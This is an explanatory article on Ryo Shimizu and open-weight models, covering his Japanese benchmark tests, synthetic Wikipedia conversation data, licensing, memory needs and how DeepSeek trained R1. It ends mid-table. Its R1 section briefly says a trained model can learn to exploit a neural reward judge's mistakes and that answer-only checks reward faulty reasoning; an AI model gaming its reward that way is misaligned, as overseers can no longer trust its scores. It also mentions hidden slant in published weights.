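# Ryo Shimizu on open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek

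## Who Ryo Shimizu is and what open-weight models are

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, entrepreneur and writer on artificial intelligence. He founded Ghelia, a company that builds AI systems for other businesses, and goes by shi3z online. Part of his work involves open-weight language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, like those behind ChatGPT. An open-weight model has trained parameters that other people can download and run, whether or not its developer has also published the training data and code. Well-known examples are Llama, from the American company Meta, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChatGPT runs on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or a licensed host.

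### From Dwango to Ghelia

According to nippon.com's author profile *Shimizu Ryō*, Ryo Shimizu studied at the University of Electro-Communications and, while a student, helped develop the operating system for Microsoft's next-generation game console. He joined the internet company Dwango in 1998, served as vice president of its North American arm, and left to found UEI (Ubiquitous Entertainment) in 2003. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a Japanese public body, recognised him as a "genius programmer/super creator", a title TechWave mentioned when he was a guest on its podcast.

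Most of what is on record about the UEI years comes from Shimizu himself, in Washio's (鷲尾) interview of about 2020, *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* ("We will build the age in which every industry turns to AI"). The setting was friendly, since the publisher, Globis Capital Partners, is an investor in Ghelia, but Shimizu was fairly blunt about his own limits. He said he had run UEI on instinct for some 14 years and found, as it grew to about 130 people, that he could not manage an organisation of more than 20. He then decided to build exactly what he wanted for once, and made enchantMOON, a tablet designed around handwriting. It led several companies to contact him, including Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL).

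Ghelia grew out of that contact. According to Sony CSL's *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence*, the laboratory and UEI began a joint project in 2014 on handwriting, image recognition and technical document search, and in June 2017 they set up Ghelia as a joint venture with a third company, WiL. Shimizu ran Ghelia. Its October 2018 press release about a partnership with the American company Cogitai quotes him as chief executive, and he still held the post when Washio spoke to him. DeveloperZine's 2026 interview *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である* ("Culture is a technique for using fewer tokens") introduces him as Ghelia's founder.

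Ghelia's early work, which had little to do with chatbots, included a system for the tutoring company Try Group that identifies a pupil's weak subjects from a test of about ten minutes. Other providers' tests took hours. Try Group did not have the data for this, so tens of thousands of pupils first had to take a test written for the purpose. Before ChatGPT was released, Ghelia's chief operating officer, Saitō, told Washio that many kinds of algorithms were already public, so the quality of the data decided who won. A firm that works this way has an obvious use for a model that it can download and retrain on a client's data.

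Shimizu himself talked about judgement in the same interview. He said software that could win at Go had most astonished people at the AI conferences he attended, because winning means reading a position, assessing it and forming a strategy. He thought AI could make management decisions from a company's accounts and, with enough data, make them more accurately than people do.

He has also written books for general readers, including *教養としてのプログラミング講座* (roughly "Programming as General Education", Chuokoron-Shinsha), *よくわかる人工知能* ("Understanding AI", Kadokawa) and *プログラミングバカ一代* (roughly "A Life Mad about Programming", Shobunsha).

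### What weights are, and what a user can do with them

A language model processes text as numbers. In *ローカルPCでのLLM（大規模言語モデル）について* ("On LLMs on Local PCs"), an explainer for non-programmers, Kutomi (2024) turns the sentence "Mary and Tom have fruits and water." into the list 576, 35, 612, 69, 156, 35, 89, 3. Each number stands for a token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark; "and" is 35 both times. The model uses such a list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the list and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

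That calculation consists mostly of multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights, and training determines them. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights to bring the predicted next token closer to the real one. For GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT came, the largest part of that text was 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages, about 410 billion tokens. After training, the weights don't change unless someone trains the model further. The whole model is the file of weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic. Kutomi finds it remarkable that some 130 gigabytes of files, with no reference source to consult, can translate, correct mistakes, write programs and quite often mislead people with falsehoods.

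Running a model locally means running it on hardware that the user controls. The user downloads the weights, loads them into the computer's graphics memory and starts the program. After that, the machine needs no internet connection, and neither the prompts nor the answers have to leave it. With a closed model, every prompt goes to the company's servers. A local model can be given an address on the user's own machine, and an application written for OpenAI's servers then needs little more than the new address to use it.

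Having the file also lets the user change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to alter its language, skills or behaviour. A single pretraining run often costs hundreds of millions of yen, but individuals can afford to fine-tune. After Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, individuals published many altered versions. Fine-tuning matters more in Japan than in the United States because developers train most base models mainly on English, and further training on Japanese text fills that gap. Users can also merge two models of the same shape. In one case Kutomi describes, researchers merged a model specialised in Japanese with one specialised in mathematics, and the result was better at Japanese than the original Japanese model. Some developers of closed models have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the customer never holds the resulting model.

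Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so a developer can also distil a closed model, with or without its owner's permission.

A downloaded file also does not change. A business that has tested its software against one version can keep that version indefinitely, while the provider of a closed model can replace or withdraw it. However, the business does not receive later corrections automatically. Anyone with the weights can also inspect them by feeding in text and recording what happens at each step inside the model. But Kutomi warns that billions of numbers are hard to interpret, that a published model might be slanted on a particular subject without anyone noticing until they used it, and that security researchers had already found vulnerabilities in GGUF, a common file format for local models.

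Late in the article, Kutomi also concedes that running a model locally has fewer advantages than one might think. Many cloud services let customers keep their conversations out of training, encrypt the traffic and offer customised versions. A beginner who wants to maintain a graphics card at home needs, in Kutomi's words, a certain resolve and a knowledgeable friend. This seems right for casual users but is less convincing for a professional programmer, because encryption doesn't help someone who wants to retrain a model or keep last year's version.

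### Open weights and open source

Meta calls Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of that term, has said that the Llama 2 licence is not. Kutomi lists some of Llama's conditions as they stood in mid-2024. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence, and users may not use the model for certain harmful purposes or train models outside the Llama family on its output (Meta relaxed this last rule with Llama 3.1). Kutomi allows that these terms may be reasonable, but they are not consistent with ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which restrict developers as little as possible.

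Besides a suitable licence, full open source requires publishing the training data and training code, so that others can check how the developer made the model and, with enough computers, make it again. Kutomi overstates how often developers release training data, writing that models for local use generally come with it; Meta has not released Llama 3's. A Japanese research group convened by the National Institute of Informatics published everything it had used to build LLM-jp-13B v2.0, which it could do partly because it was not selling anything. It trained the model on about 260 billion tokens, half of them Japanese, with 128 graphics processors.

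Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users may do almost anything with the weights, but the licence does not entitle them to the text Alibaba trained the model on.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether a person can run a downloaded model depends first of all on memory, and the sum is simple:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

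Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes (GB). Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 4 GB.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
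| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

Actual file sizes are close to the formula's results. Kutomi found about 13 GB for models with 7 billion parameters, compared with 14 GB from the formula, and about 130 GB for models with 70 billion, compared with 140 GB. Rounded parameter counts and the two definitions of a gigabyte probably explain the difference.

Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while four bits can represent only 16. Quality falls as the rounding gets coarser, but Kutomi thinks most tasks hardly suffer at 4 bits. The most extreme version in the article keeps just three values, −1, 0 and 1, and cuts the file to about a tenth of its size. This agrees with the formula, since choosing among three values takes about 1.6 bits, a tenth of 16.

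While generating text, the software keeps the weights in memory, along with intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, these results are 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits. A short chat needs little extra memory, but a document of 100,000 tokens adds about 13 GB, more than three times the size of the 4-bit weights.

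A model also can't take up all of a machine's memory. Kutomi reports that a graphics card with 24 GB handles models of just under 20 GB. On Macs, whose processors share one pool of memory, he reports that 64 GB reliably runs models of a little over 20 GB and 128 GB runs models of a little over 50 GB. An ordinary processor with ordinary memory also works, but takes dozens of times as long. By these figures, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs the larger Mac, while Qwen 3.8 27B fits on the smaller one. The programmer Simon Willison calls 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop, though he complains that this model overthinks wildly by default.

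The 671-billion-parameter row is for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are mixture-of-experts models. A conventional, "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. V3 and R1 use about 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters per token. Each parameter in use requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 74 billion operations, an eighteenth of the 1.3 trillion that a dense model of the same size would need.

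The memory requirement does not shrink with it. The router chooses experts again for every token in every such layer, so the next token may require experts that the last one did not, and all of them have to be available. A user could leave them on disk and load them when needed, but 37 billion parameters at 4 bits take up 18.5 GB, and a drive that reads 5 GB a second would in the worst case need nearly four seconds per token. Holding all 336 GB in graphics memory requires at least five of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 cards. Kutomi put the price of one at over 5 million yen in 2024, so the cards alone would cost more than 25 million yen. Far fewer people can therefore run such a model at a useful speed than can download it.

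### Evidence about Shimizu's position

Shimizu's views on such models have to come from his own words. Interviews are the obvious place to look, though the interviewer chooses the questions and an editor chooses the extracts. The record of what he has released and tried out shows what he found worth his time, but not necessarily why. Whether he is right depends on other people's measurements of the models' quality, cost and safety.

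Some of that record is on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where his profile lists the name Ryo Shimizu with the handle shi3z. In one entry, he reports getting an error when he tried to run InternLM 2.5 on a machine with four 80 GB graphics cards. This open-weight model has 7 billion parameters, and he was using a version for inputs of up to a million tokens. The four cards hold 320 GB in total, which is over twenty times what that model's weights need at 16 bits per parameter, but about 16 GB less than DeepSeek's weights need at 4 bits.

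## Shimizu's own work with Llama and other open models

Shimizu had been working with open models since at least 2023, before he reported the InternLM error. That year he tested how well several of them handled Japanese, and he later used a descendant of Llama 2 to write Japanese conversations for training other models. His use of four graphics cards was reasonable, since a million tokens of input would take up about 131 GB of memory at Llama 3.1 8B's rate. On Hugging Face, he has also bookmarked Vicuna 33B, a chat model built on Llama, and a Japanese translation of Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers from the American company Databricks.

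### Testing open models in Japanese

Shimizu used Japanese MT-Bench, which Stability AI's Japanese branch adapted from an English test. It consists of 80 two-turn dialogues on subjects such as writing, role-play, mathematics, coding and the humanities. In one, the model has to explain what superposition means in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement, then say which assumptions its answer contained and whether they are valid. Such questions have no answer key. The tester has a stronger model, usually a version of GPT-4, mark each reply from 1 to 10. The final score is the average of the 160 marks.

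His results survive in *Shisa 7B* (Lin, 2023), the release notes for a Japanese-English model that Leonard Lin and three colleagues published that December. The notes credit eight scores to shi3z. The other scores in the table below come from Lin's team. Most details of the Japanese models come from a catalogue that volunteers maintain for LLM-jp, the research group that developed the model in the last row.

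| Model | How its developer made it | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Closed | 9.40 | Lin's team |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 8.41 | Shimizu |
| Qwen 14B Chat | Alibaba's own base model | 7.47 | Lin's team |
| Shisa 7B | Mistral 7B plus 8 billion tokens | 5.23 | Lin's team |
| ELYZA Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B plus 18 billion tokens | 4.86 | Shimizu |
| Japanese StableLM Gamma 7B | Mistral 7B plus 100 billion tokens | 4.01 | Shimizu |
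| Japanese StableLM Alpha 7B | From scratch, 750 billion tokens | 2.74 | Shimizu |
| Mistral 7B OpenOrca-ja | Mistral 7B | 2.23 | Shimizu |
| Youri 7B Chat | Llama 2 7B plus 40 billion tokens | 2.00 | Shimizu |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B, no added Japanese stage | 1.78 | Shimizu |
| LLM-jp 13B | From scratch, 300 billion tokens | 1.31 | Shimizu |

The best open model Shimizu tested was more than three and a half points behind GPT-3.5, the weaker of OpenAI's two main models. Several others scored close to 1.00, the lowest possible score. The amount of extra training text doesn't explain the ranking. ELYZA and the Japanese company rinna both started from Llama 2 7B, but rinna's model, Youri, scored less than half as high as ELYZA's despite being trained on more than twice as much additional text.

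Lin suspected that the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, had held some Japanese models back. His team fine-tuned the Gamma model's base on their own data, and the result scored 5.65, compared with 4.01 for Stability AI's version. That is a fairly striking gain for the same base model, but Shimizu measured the 4.01 and the team measured the 5.65, so part of the difference could come from how each ran the test.

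Lin does not say which judge or settings Shimizu used. Lin's own team used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, so the 9.40 at the top of the table is GPT-4's score for its own answers. Shimizu's judge was probably not unusually harsh, since it gave GPT-3.5 an 8.41. A formatting problem is harder to rule out, because each open model uses a particular prompt layout and may answer badly with any other. Lin's team also had trouble with default prompts and parameters.

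The scores also vary by chance. If each mark varies by about 3 points when the tester repeats a question, an average of 160 marks varies by about 3 ÷ √160, or 0.24 points, from one run to the next. Lin regularly saw swings of half a point or more, even though his team generated four answers to every question to steady the average. He asked readers to treat the scores as a rough direction, not a ranking. On that advice, the order of OpenOrca-ja, Youri and Mistral Instruct is not meaningful, because they are within half a point of each other. The gap between GPT-3.5 and ELYZA is about seven times that size and is much harder to attribute to chance.

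The questions are another weakness. Uematsu (植松), Fukuda (福田) and colleagues at Waseda University and LINE Yahoo object that 80 dialogues are too few and that the second question never depends on the first answer. In the superposition dialogue, for example, a tester can ask about "assumptions" whatever the model has just written. The researchers set out to build a replacement with about 5,000 questions, in which each follow-up responds to a particular answer.

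So the scores are good evidence that small open models were poor at Japanese conversation in late 2023, but they don't reliably show which model was best.

### Turning Wikipedia into conversations

Fine-tuning a chat model requires example conversations, which are slow to write by hand, so Shimizu generated them with LLaMA Pro 8B Instruct. Tencent's ARC laboratory had made that model by adding layers to Llama 2 7B. Shimizu used it to turn text from a copy of Japanese Wikipedia dated July 20, 2023 into conversations of several turns, and a program then screened the results.

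In the first run, seven 80 GB A100 graphics cards produced 10,000 conversations in 24 hours, but only about 3,000 were usable. Shimizu published those with a warning that no person had screened them and that some strange dialogue might remain. In the same series, shi3z's *ja_conv_wikipedia_llama2pro8b_10k* contains about 10,900 rows. A longer run on the same kind of machine produced 60,000 conversations in 18 days. Shimizu credited the computing to the "Tsuginosuke AI SuperComputer" of a company called FreeAI.

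The first run took 168 card-hours and the long one 3,024, so each conversation in the long run took about three times as much computing. The conversations may have been longer, or the 60,000 may count only those that passed the screening. In the one run for which Shimizu gave a figure, screening removed about 70% of the output. At the first run's speed, 18 days would yield 180,000 conversations, and 30% of that is 54,000. One A100 has room for several copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, so he needed the seven cards for speed, not memory. The scale of the work was well beyond a hobbyist's laptop.

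Shimizu's descriptions of the datasets include no test of a model trained on them. The closest evidence is an experiment at Toshiba with a similar method. In *LLMの生成・翻訳による指示・応答データセット構築* ("Building instruction-response datasets through generation and translation by LLMs"), Kato and Nakata (加藤 and 中田) had the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 write instructions and answers in English, its strongest language, and then had Llama 2 70B translate them into Japanese. They fine-tuned one copy of Swallow 7B, a Japanese model, on this data and another on an existing dataset, and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The copy trained on the new data won about 75% of the time. It also won more than 60% of comparisons with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The benchmark has only 80 questions, which puts a 60% win rate about two standard errors above an even split, so the 75% result is more convincing.

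The Toshiba result supports Shimizu's general idea, though it may not apply to his data. His model had about a ninth as many parameters and had to write directly in Japanese, but it had a Japanese article to work from, which should have reduced the need to invent facts.

### Whose output may train whose model

Shimizu released the conversations under the Llama 2 licence and told users they could therefore use them in commercial services. This is true for nearly every company, but the licence also bans using Llama output to train models outside the Llama family, an important restriction for training data. A company could fine-tune ELYZA's model or Youri on Shimizu's conversations, because both descend from Llama 2. On a plain reading, it could not do the same with Shisa 7B or StableLM Gamma, which descend from Mistral 7B. The Toshiba experiment complied with the licence because Swallow 7B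 is also a Llama 2 model.

Data from a closed model comes with a different restriction. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Japanese developers face this issue with *OpenOrca-train-ja*, another maker's translation of a dataset written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It has the permissive MIT licence, but its maker is unsure about OpenAI's terms and advises caution in commercial use. The licence doesn't remove that uncertainty, because it can pass on only the rights that the person granting it has.

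Shisa 7B raised the same problem. Lin's team extended Mistral's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, to handle Japanese more than twice as efficiently. They then trained the model further on 8 billion mainly Japanese tokens and fine-tuned it on machine-translated and newly generated conversations. Finally, they trained it on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. GPT-4 had written the preferred Japanese answers, and an earlier version of Shisa had written the rejected ones.

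The team released everything under Apache 2.0. LLM-jp lists that licence with a question mark. It does the same for several other models whose developers used data from OpenAI's models, such as ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had saved. Shimizu used a Llama model for this step, so it fell under Meta's terms instead of OpenAI's.

In July 2024, Meta relaxed its rule on using Llama's output to train other models. Developers who distribute a model trained on the output of Llama 3.1 or later must now put "Llama" at the start of its name. A model can still be subject to more than one company's terms. The Swallow Project's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) presents a 70-billion-parameter Japanese model that allows commercial use, but users must follow both the Llama 3.3 licence and the use restrictions for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

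### What followed the 2023 scores

Open models improved quickly at Japanese after Shimizu's tests. In June 2025, *Shisa V2 405B* (Lin, 2025) announced a model built on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the largest version of Llama 3.1. Training it took more than 50 times the computing used for the team's 70-billion-parameter model. According to the team's report, which Willison quotes, only three other groups were known to have published a full fine-tune of a Llama model this large, and the training barely fitted in the memory of the H100 cards even after the team had applied every memory optimization it could.

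According to Willison, the team found that the new model outperformed GPT-4 in Japanese. GPT-4 was therefore no longer good enough to judge it, so they switched to GPT-4.1. In 2023 an OpenAI model had been both the judge and the top entry in the table. The comparison is limited because the team was testing its own product, GPT-4 was more than two years old by then, and a model with 405 billion parameters has little in common with the 7-billion-parameter models Shimizu tested. At 16 bits, the larger model's weights take 810 GB, more than his seven A100s could hold, though they would fit at 4 bits.

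Smaller models show the change better. An 8-billion-parameter model in *Shisa V2.1*, a later family from the same developers, scores 8.93 on Japanese MT-Bench, while Shisa 7B scored 5.23 in 2023. Even the 1.2-billion-parameter version scores 6.69, higher than any open model in Shimizu's tests. Part of the improvement came from a method like Shimizu's. The developers had their 405-billion-parameter model write new answers for their training dataset, and models trained on it scored noticeably higher.

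The size of the improvement is uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo graded V2.1, while the 2023 scores come from the older GPT-4 or a judge that Shimizu chose. According to the documentation for *shaberi*, the developers' testing software, judges grade very differently, and scores are comparable only when the prompt and judge are the same. The test has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. The 14-billion-parameter V2.1 scores 9.28 and the 70-billion-parameter one 9.26, although the larger model is slightly ahead on the developers' broader Japanese average.

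By November 2025 the developers considered the GPT-4 judges inadequate and had switched to GPT-5.1, which they found stricter. They rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both closed, the best models in Japanese.

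## What Shimizu says about DeepSeek, openness and safety

A limited search found no post, column, talk or interview in which Shimizu discusses DeepSeek, compares open models with closed laboratories, or raises a safety concern such as misuse, censorship or data going to China. He may have done so somewhere the search missed, so his views on these subjects are unknown. The recent statements it did find come from a two-part interview of October 2026 about how AI is changing programmers' work. DeepSeek's releases still matter to people who download, run and retrain models, as he does, because they changed the models available to them.

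### DeepSeek's 2025 releases

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before answering. In *DeepSeek*, an article for general readers in Japan, FRIDAY DIGITAL asked the model whether DeepSeek was smarter than humans. After six seconds of working, it answered that it could process information efficiently but lacked human creativity, ethics and intuition from experience.

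The release also included R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. DeepSeek published R1 and R1-Zero under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed users to train other models on their output. Meta's terms for Llama 2, on a plain reading, barred the use of Shimizu's Wikipedia conversations to train any Mistral model. Conversations written by R1 would not have been subject to that restriction.

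"Open-weight" is a more accurate term for R1 than "open source", because DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method but not the training data. R1 is often called open source anyway. TogoTV's *Nature論文座談会(DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning)* (2025), a recorded talk for Japanese bioinformaticians about the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, introduces it as open source.

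Miura (三浦, 2025), in *中国視点で考える「DeepSeek」ショック* ("The DeepSeek shock from China's point of view"), notes that R1 matched or beat o1-1217, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, on five of the six benchmarks in DeepSeek's paper. "Matched" is more accurate, because R1 led on three of the five by less than one point and trailed on the other two by a point or less. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 79.8% against 79.2%, a lead smaller than the three-plus points that one problem is worth. On the sixth benchmark, graduate-level science questions, it was clearly behind, with 71.5% against 75.7%. Still, R1 compared far better with OpenAI's models than the open models Shimizu tested in 2023, which were far behind even GPT-3.5, though his tests were in Japanese.

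DeepSeek kept releasing weights for the rest of the year.

| 2025 | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| January | R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models | Reasoning before the answer |
| March | V3-0324 | Better version of the ordinary chat model, now under the MIT licence |
| May | R1-0528 | Higher scores, fewer invented facts, support for calling other software |
| August | V3.1 | One model that can answer with or without reasoning |
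| September | V3.2-Exp | Cheaper processing of long inputs |
| November | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Writing and checking mathematical proofs |
| December | V3.2 | Full release of the September design |

The claims for R1-0528 are DeepSeek's own. According to MacStories' *Testing DeepSeek R1-0528 on the M3 Ultra Mac Studio*, early tests by Artificial Analysis confirmed an improvement but placed the model behind OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high. OpenAI had newer models than o1 by then, so DeepSeek's rough tie with OpenAI in January had lasted only a few months.

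The MacStories writer tried several quantized versions of the full R1 on a desktop Mac. The weights need about 336 GB of memory at 4 bits, and Apple sold that Mac with up to 512 GB, so a private person with a lot of money could run the full model. Shimizu's seven A100 cards had 560 GB in total. That is also enough at 4 bits, but not at 8 bits, where the weights need about 671 GB. DeepSeek released most of the weights at 8 bits.

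For most people, the distilled models were the practical choice. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and takes about 3 GB at 16 bits. A Japanese user describes trying it on an ordinary Mac mini in the Zenn article *「DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B」をM2 Pro Mac miniで動かしてみた* ("I tried running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on an M2 Pro Mac mini"). The model is a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers, not R1 itself, so a bad result from it is weak evidence about R1.

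Willison found weights for two of DeepSeek's 2026 models, V4-Pro from April and V4-Flash-0731 from July, but the next Pro model, V4 Pro 0813, arrived only as a paid service. He thought DeepSeek would probably publish its weights too, but could not confirm it. Until a company publishes a model's weights, users of that model depend on the company just as they would on OpenAI.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

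DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. It gave the model problems whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics with known results and coding tasks with tests. The model wrote several attempts at each problem. The program rewarded correct final answers, and separately rewarded putting the working and the answer in the right places. The model had no human-written solutions to copy.

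DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the rest of its group, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If 12 of the 16 are right, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only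 some of the time.

Older methods used a second large model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt should do. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory. It also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning at this stage, because the model being trained can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. The drawback is that the program checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

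R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, and its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without anyone asking for longer answers. However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

R1 itself took more steps. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand long worked examples, then ran the same kind of reward training, with an extra reward for staying in one language. That extra reward made the working more readable but lowered scores slightly. Next, DeepSeek had the model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and added examples of writing, factual questions and other ordinary tasks, for about 800,000 examples in all. It fine-tuned V3-Base again on these and finished with another round of reward training, in which neural networks did judge some answers, since no program can check whether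 an essay is helpful.

That limit matters for the kind of work Shimizu did in 2023, because open-ended conversation has no correct answers to check against. Rewarding checkable answers makes a model better at mathematics and code, but improves its conversation only indirectly. DeepSeek also warned that it had optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and that the model might mix languages when users wrote in other languages. A user could therefore ask a question in Japanese and get the model's reasoning in English.

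Daisuke Okanohara, a co-founder of the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks who posts as hillbig, thought DeepSeek's paper was the first published account of how to train a model comparable to o1. Scrapbox's *DeepSeek-R1*, a page of shared notes, includes his comment. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible but had not explained how to make one, while DeepSeek's paper gave other developers a method they could try on their own models.

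### Distillation into Llama and Qwen

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune four Qwen models and two Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Shimizu had done something similar with Wikipedia, but DeepSeek had a much stronger model to write the examples, and its program could check whether answers in mathematics and code were right. A program that screens free conversation has to use cruder signs of quality.

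DeepSeek tested whether a small model needs examples from a stronger one. It trained Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base model directly with rewards, as it had trained R1-Zero, and the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's examples, without any reward training. So a developer without a huge computer gets much better results by fine-tuning on a strong model's examples than by repeating the reward training, but someone has to build and share the strong model first.

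The Linux Foundation's *DeepSeek Proves It* treats this as a case for open source. It argues that open development assumes others will build on earlier work. DeepSeek improved Llama and Qwen models that other companies had published and released the results, so everyone ended up with better small models. The Foundation exists to promote open source, but the facts support its argument here. DeepSeek needed Llama's weights to fine-tune it this way, and other developers can now train the results further.

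DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, but its two Llama-based models still fall under Meta's Llama licences. DeepSeek named them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, although Meta's naming rule requires "Llama" to come first.

### What the reported training cost includes

The training cost of about $5.6 million that newspapers attributed to R1 is for V3, the model R1 is built on. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 cards by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The H800 is a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China because of American export controls.

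DeepSeek published a separate figure for R1 only in September 2025, with the *Nature* paper:

| Stage | Card-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. Quoting $294,000 as the cost of building R1 leaves out about 95% of the computing, since the reward training needed V3-Base as its starting point.

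Even the larger sum covers only the rent for the successful runs. DeepSeek said that its V3 figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also leaves out wages, data and the purchase of the cards. Miura reports suspicions in early 2025 that development had cost more than DeepSeek stated. With those expenses included, it certainly had, but that doesn't make the published figure false. It is a plausible estimate of what it would cost to rent the machines and repeat the final runs with the method already worked out. People were wrong to compare it with an American company's entire budget.

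Miura also mentions a suspicion that part of the development had involved improper conduct. At the time, OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Anthropic later made a more detailed accusation in a 2026 report on "distillation attacks". According to the summary in Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, a bibliography, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million conversations from its models through over 24,000 fake accounts.

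Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the total doesn't show how much DeepSeek took or whether any of it went into R1. But if the accusation is right, the Linux Foundation's account of open models building on one another is incomplete. Some of the material would have come from a closed laboratory that had not agreed to share it, and that laboratory would have paid part of the cost of making a good open model.

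### The October 2026 interviews

The two articles DeveloperZine published in October 2026 draw on an interview Shimizu gave to AIdiver, an AI publication. The first is about "vibe coding", a term from February 2025 for having an AI write software from a description in ordinary language, with little attention to the code. Within about a year and a half, according to DeveloperZine, AI had gone from building prototypes to cloning a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes.

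The article takes its title from Shimizu's claim that culture is a technique for using fewer tokens. The Japanese word for culture here, *kyōyō*, means broad general learning and also appears in the title of his book on programming as general education. He seems to mean that someone who knows more can tell the AI what they want in fewer words and with fewer failed attempts.

This advice applies to both open and closed models. An answer with 10,000 tokens of working costs about two cents at the $2.19 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1, and 60 cents at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1. On a home computer that produces 20 tokens a second, there is no per-token charge, but the user waits more than eight minutes. A programmer who needs five attempts instead of one spends five times as much money or time.

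In the second article, Shimizu argues that what remains for engineers is "being human", not skill at writing code. Writing programs used to be most of an engineer's job, he says, but AI now does much of the writing, and people spend more of their time waiting for the AI to finish. He concludes that an engineer's value is moving to psychology, general learning and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking. He thinks companies will need engineers who can think of something to make for somebody else.

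The first part of this is hard to dispute in 2026. The conclusion also depends on AI not becoming equally good at working out what people want. Shimizu could answer that predicting what people want is different from caring about them. That may be so, but an employer who pays for useful software might not pay extra for the caring.

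## How far independent evidence supports the case for open models

Many programmers and companies argue for running open-weight models on their own machines. They say these models are now almost as good as closed ones, cost less to use, and let them keep confidential data in-house. Critics mostly worry about safety, because criminals can download the same models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

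In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days. He used the Progress Index, a fixed scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis made for comparing models of different ages. For each open model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

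| Open model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

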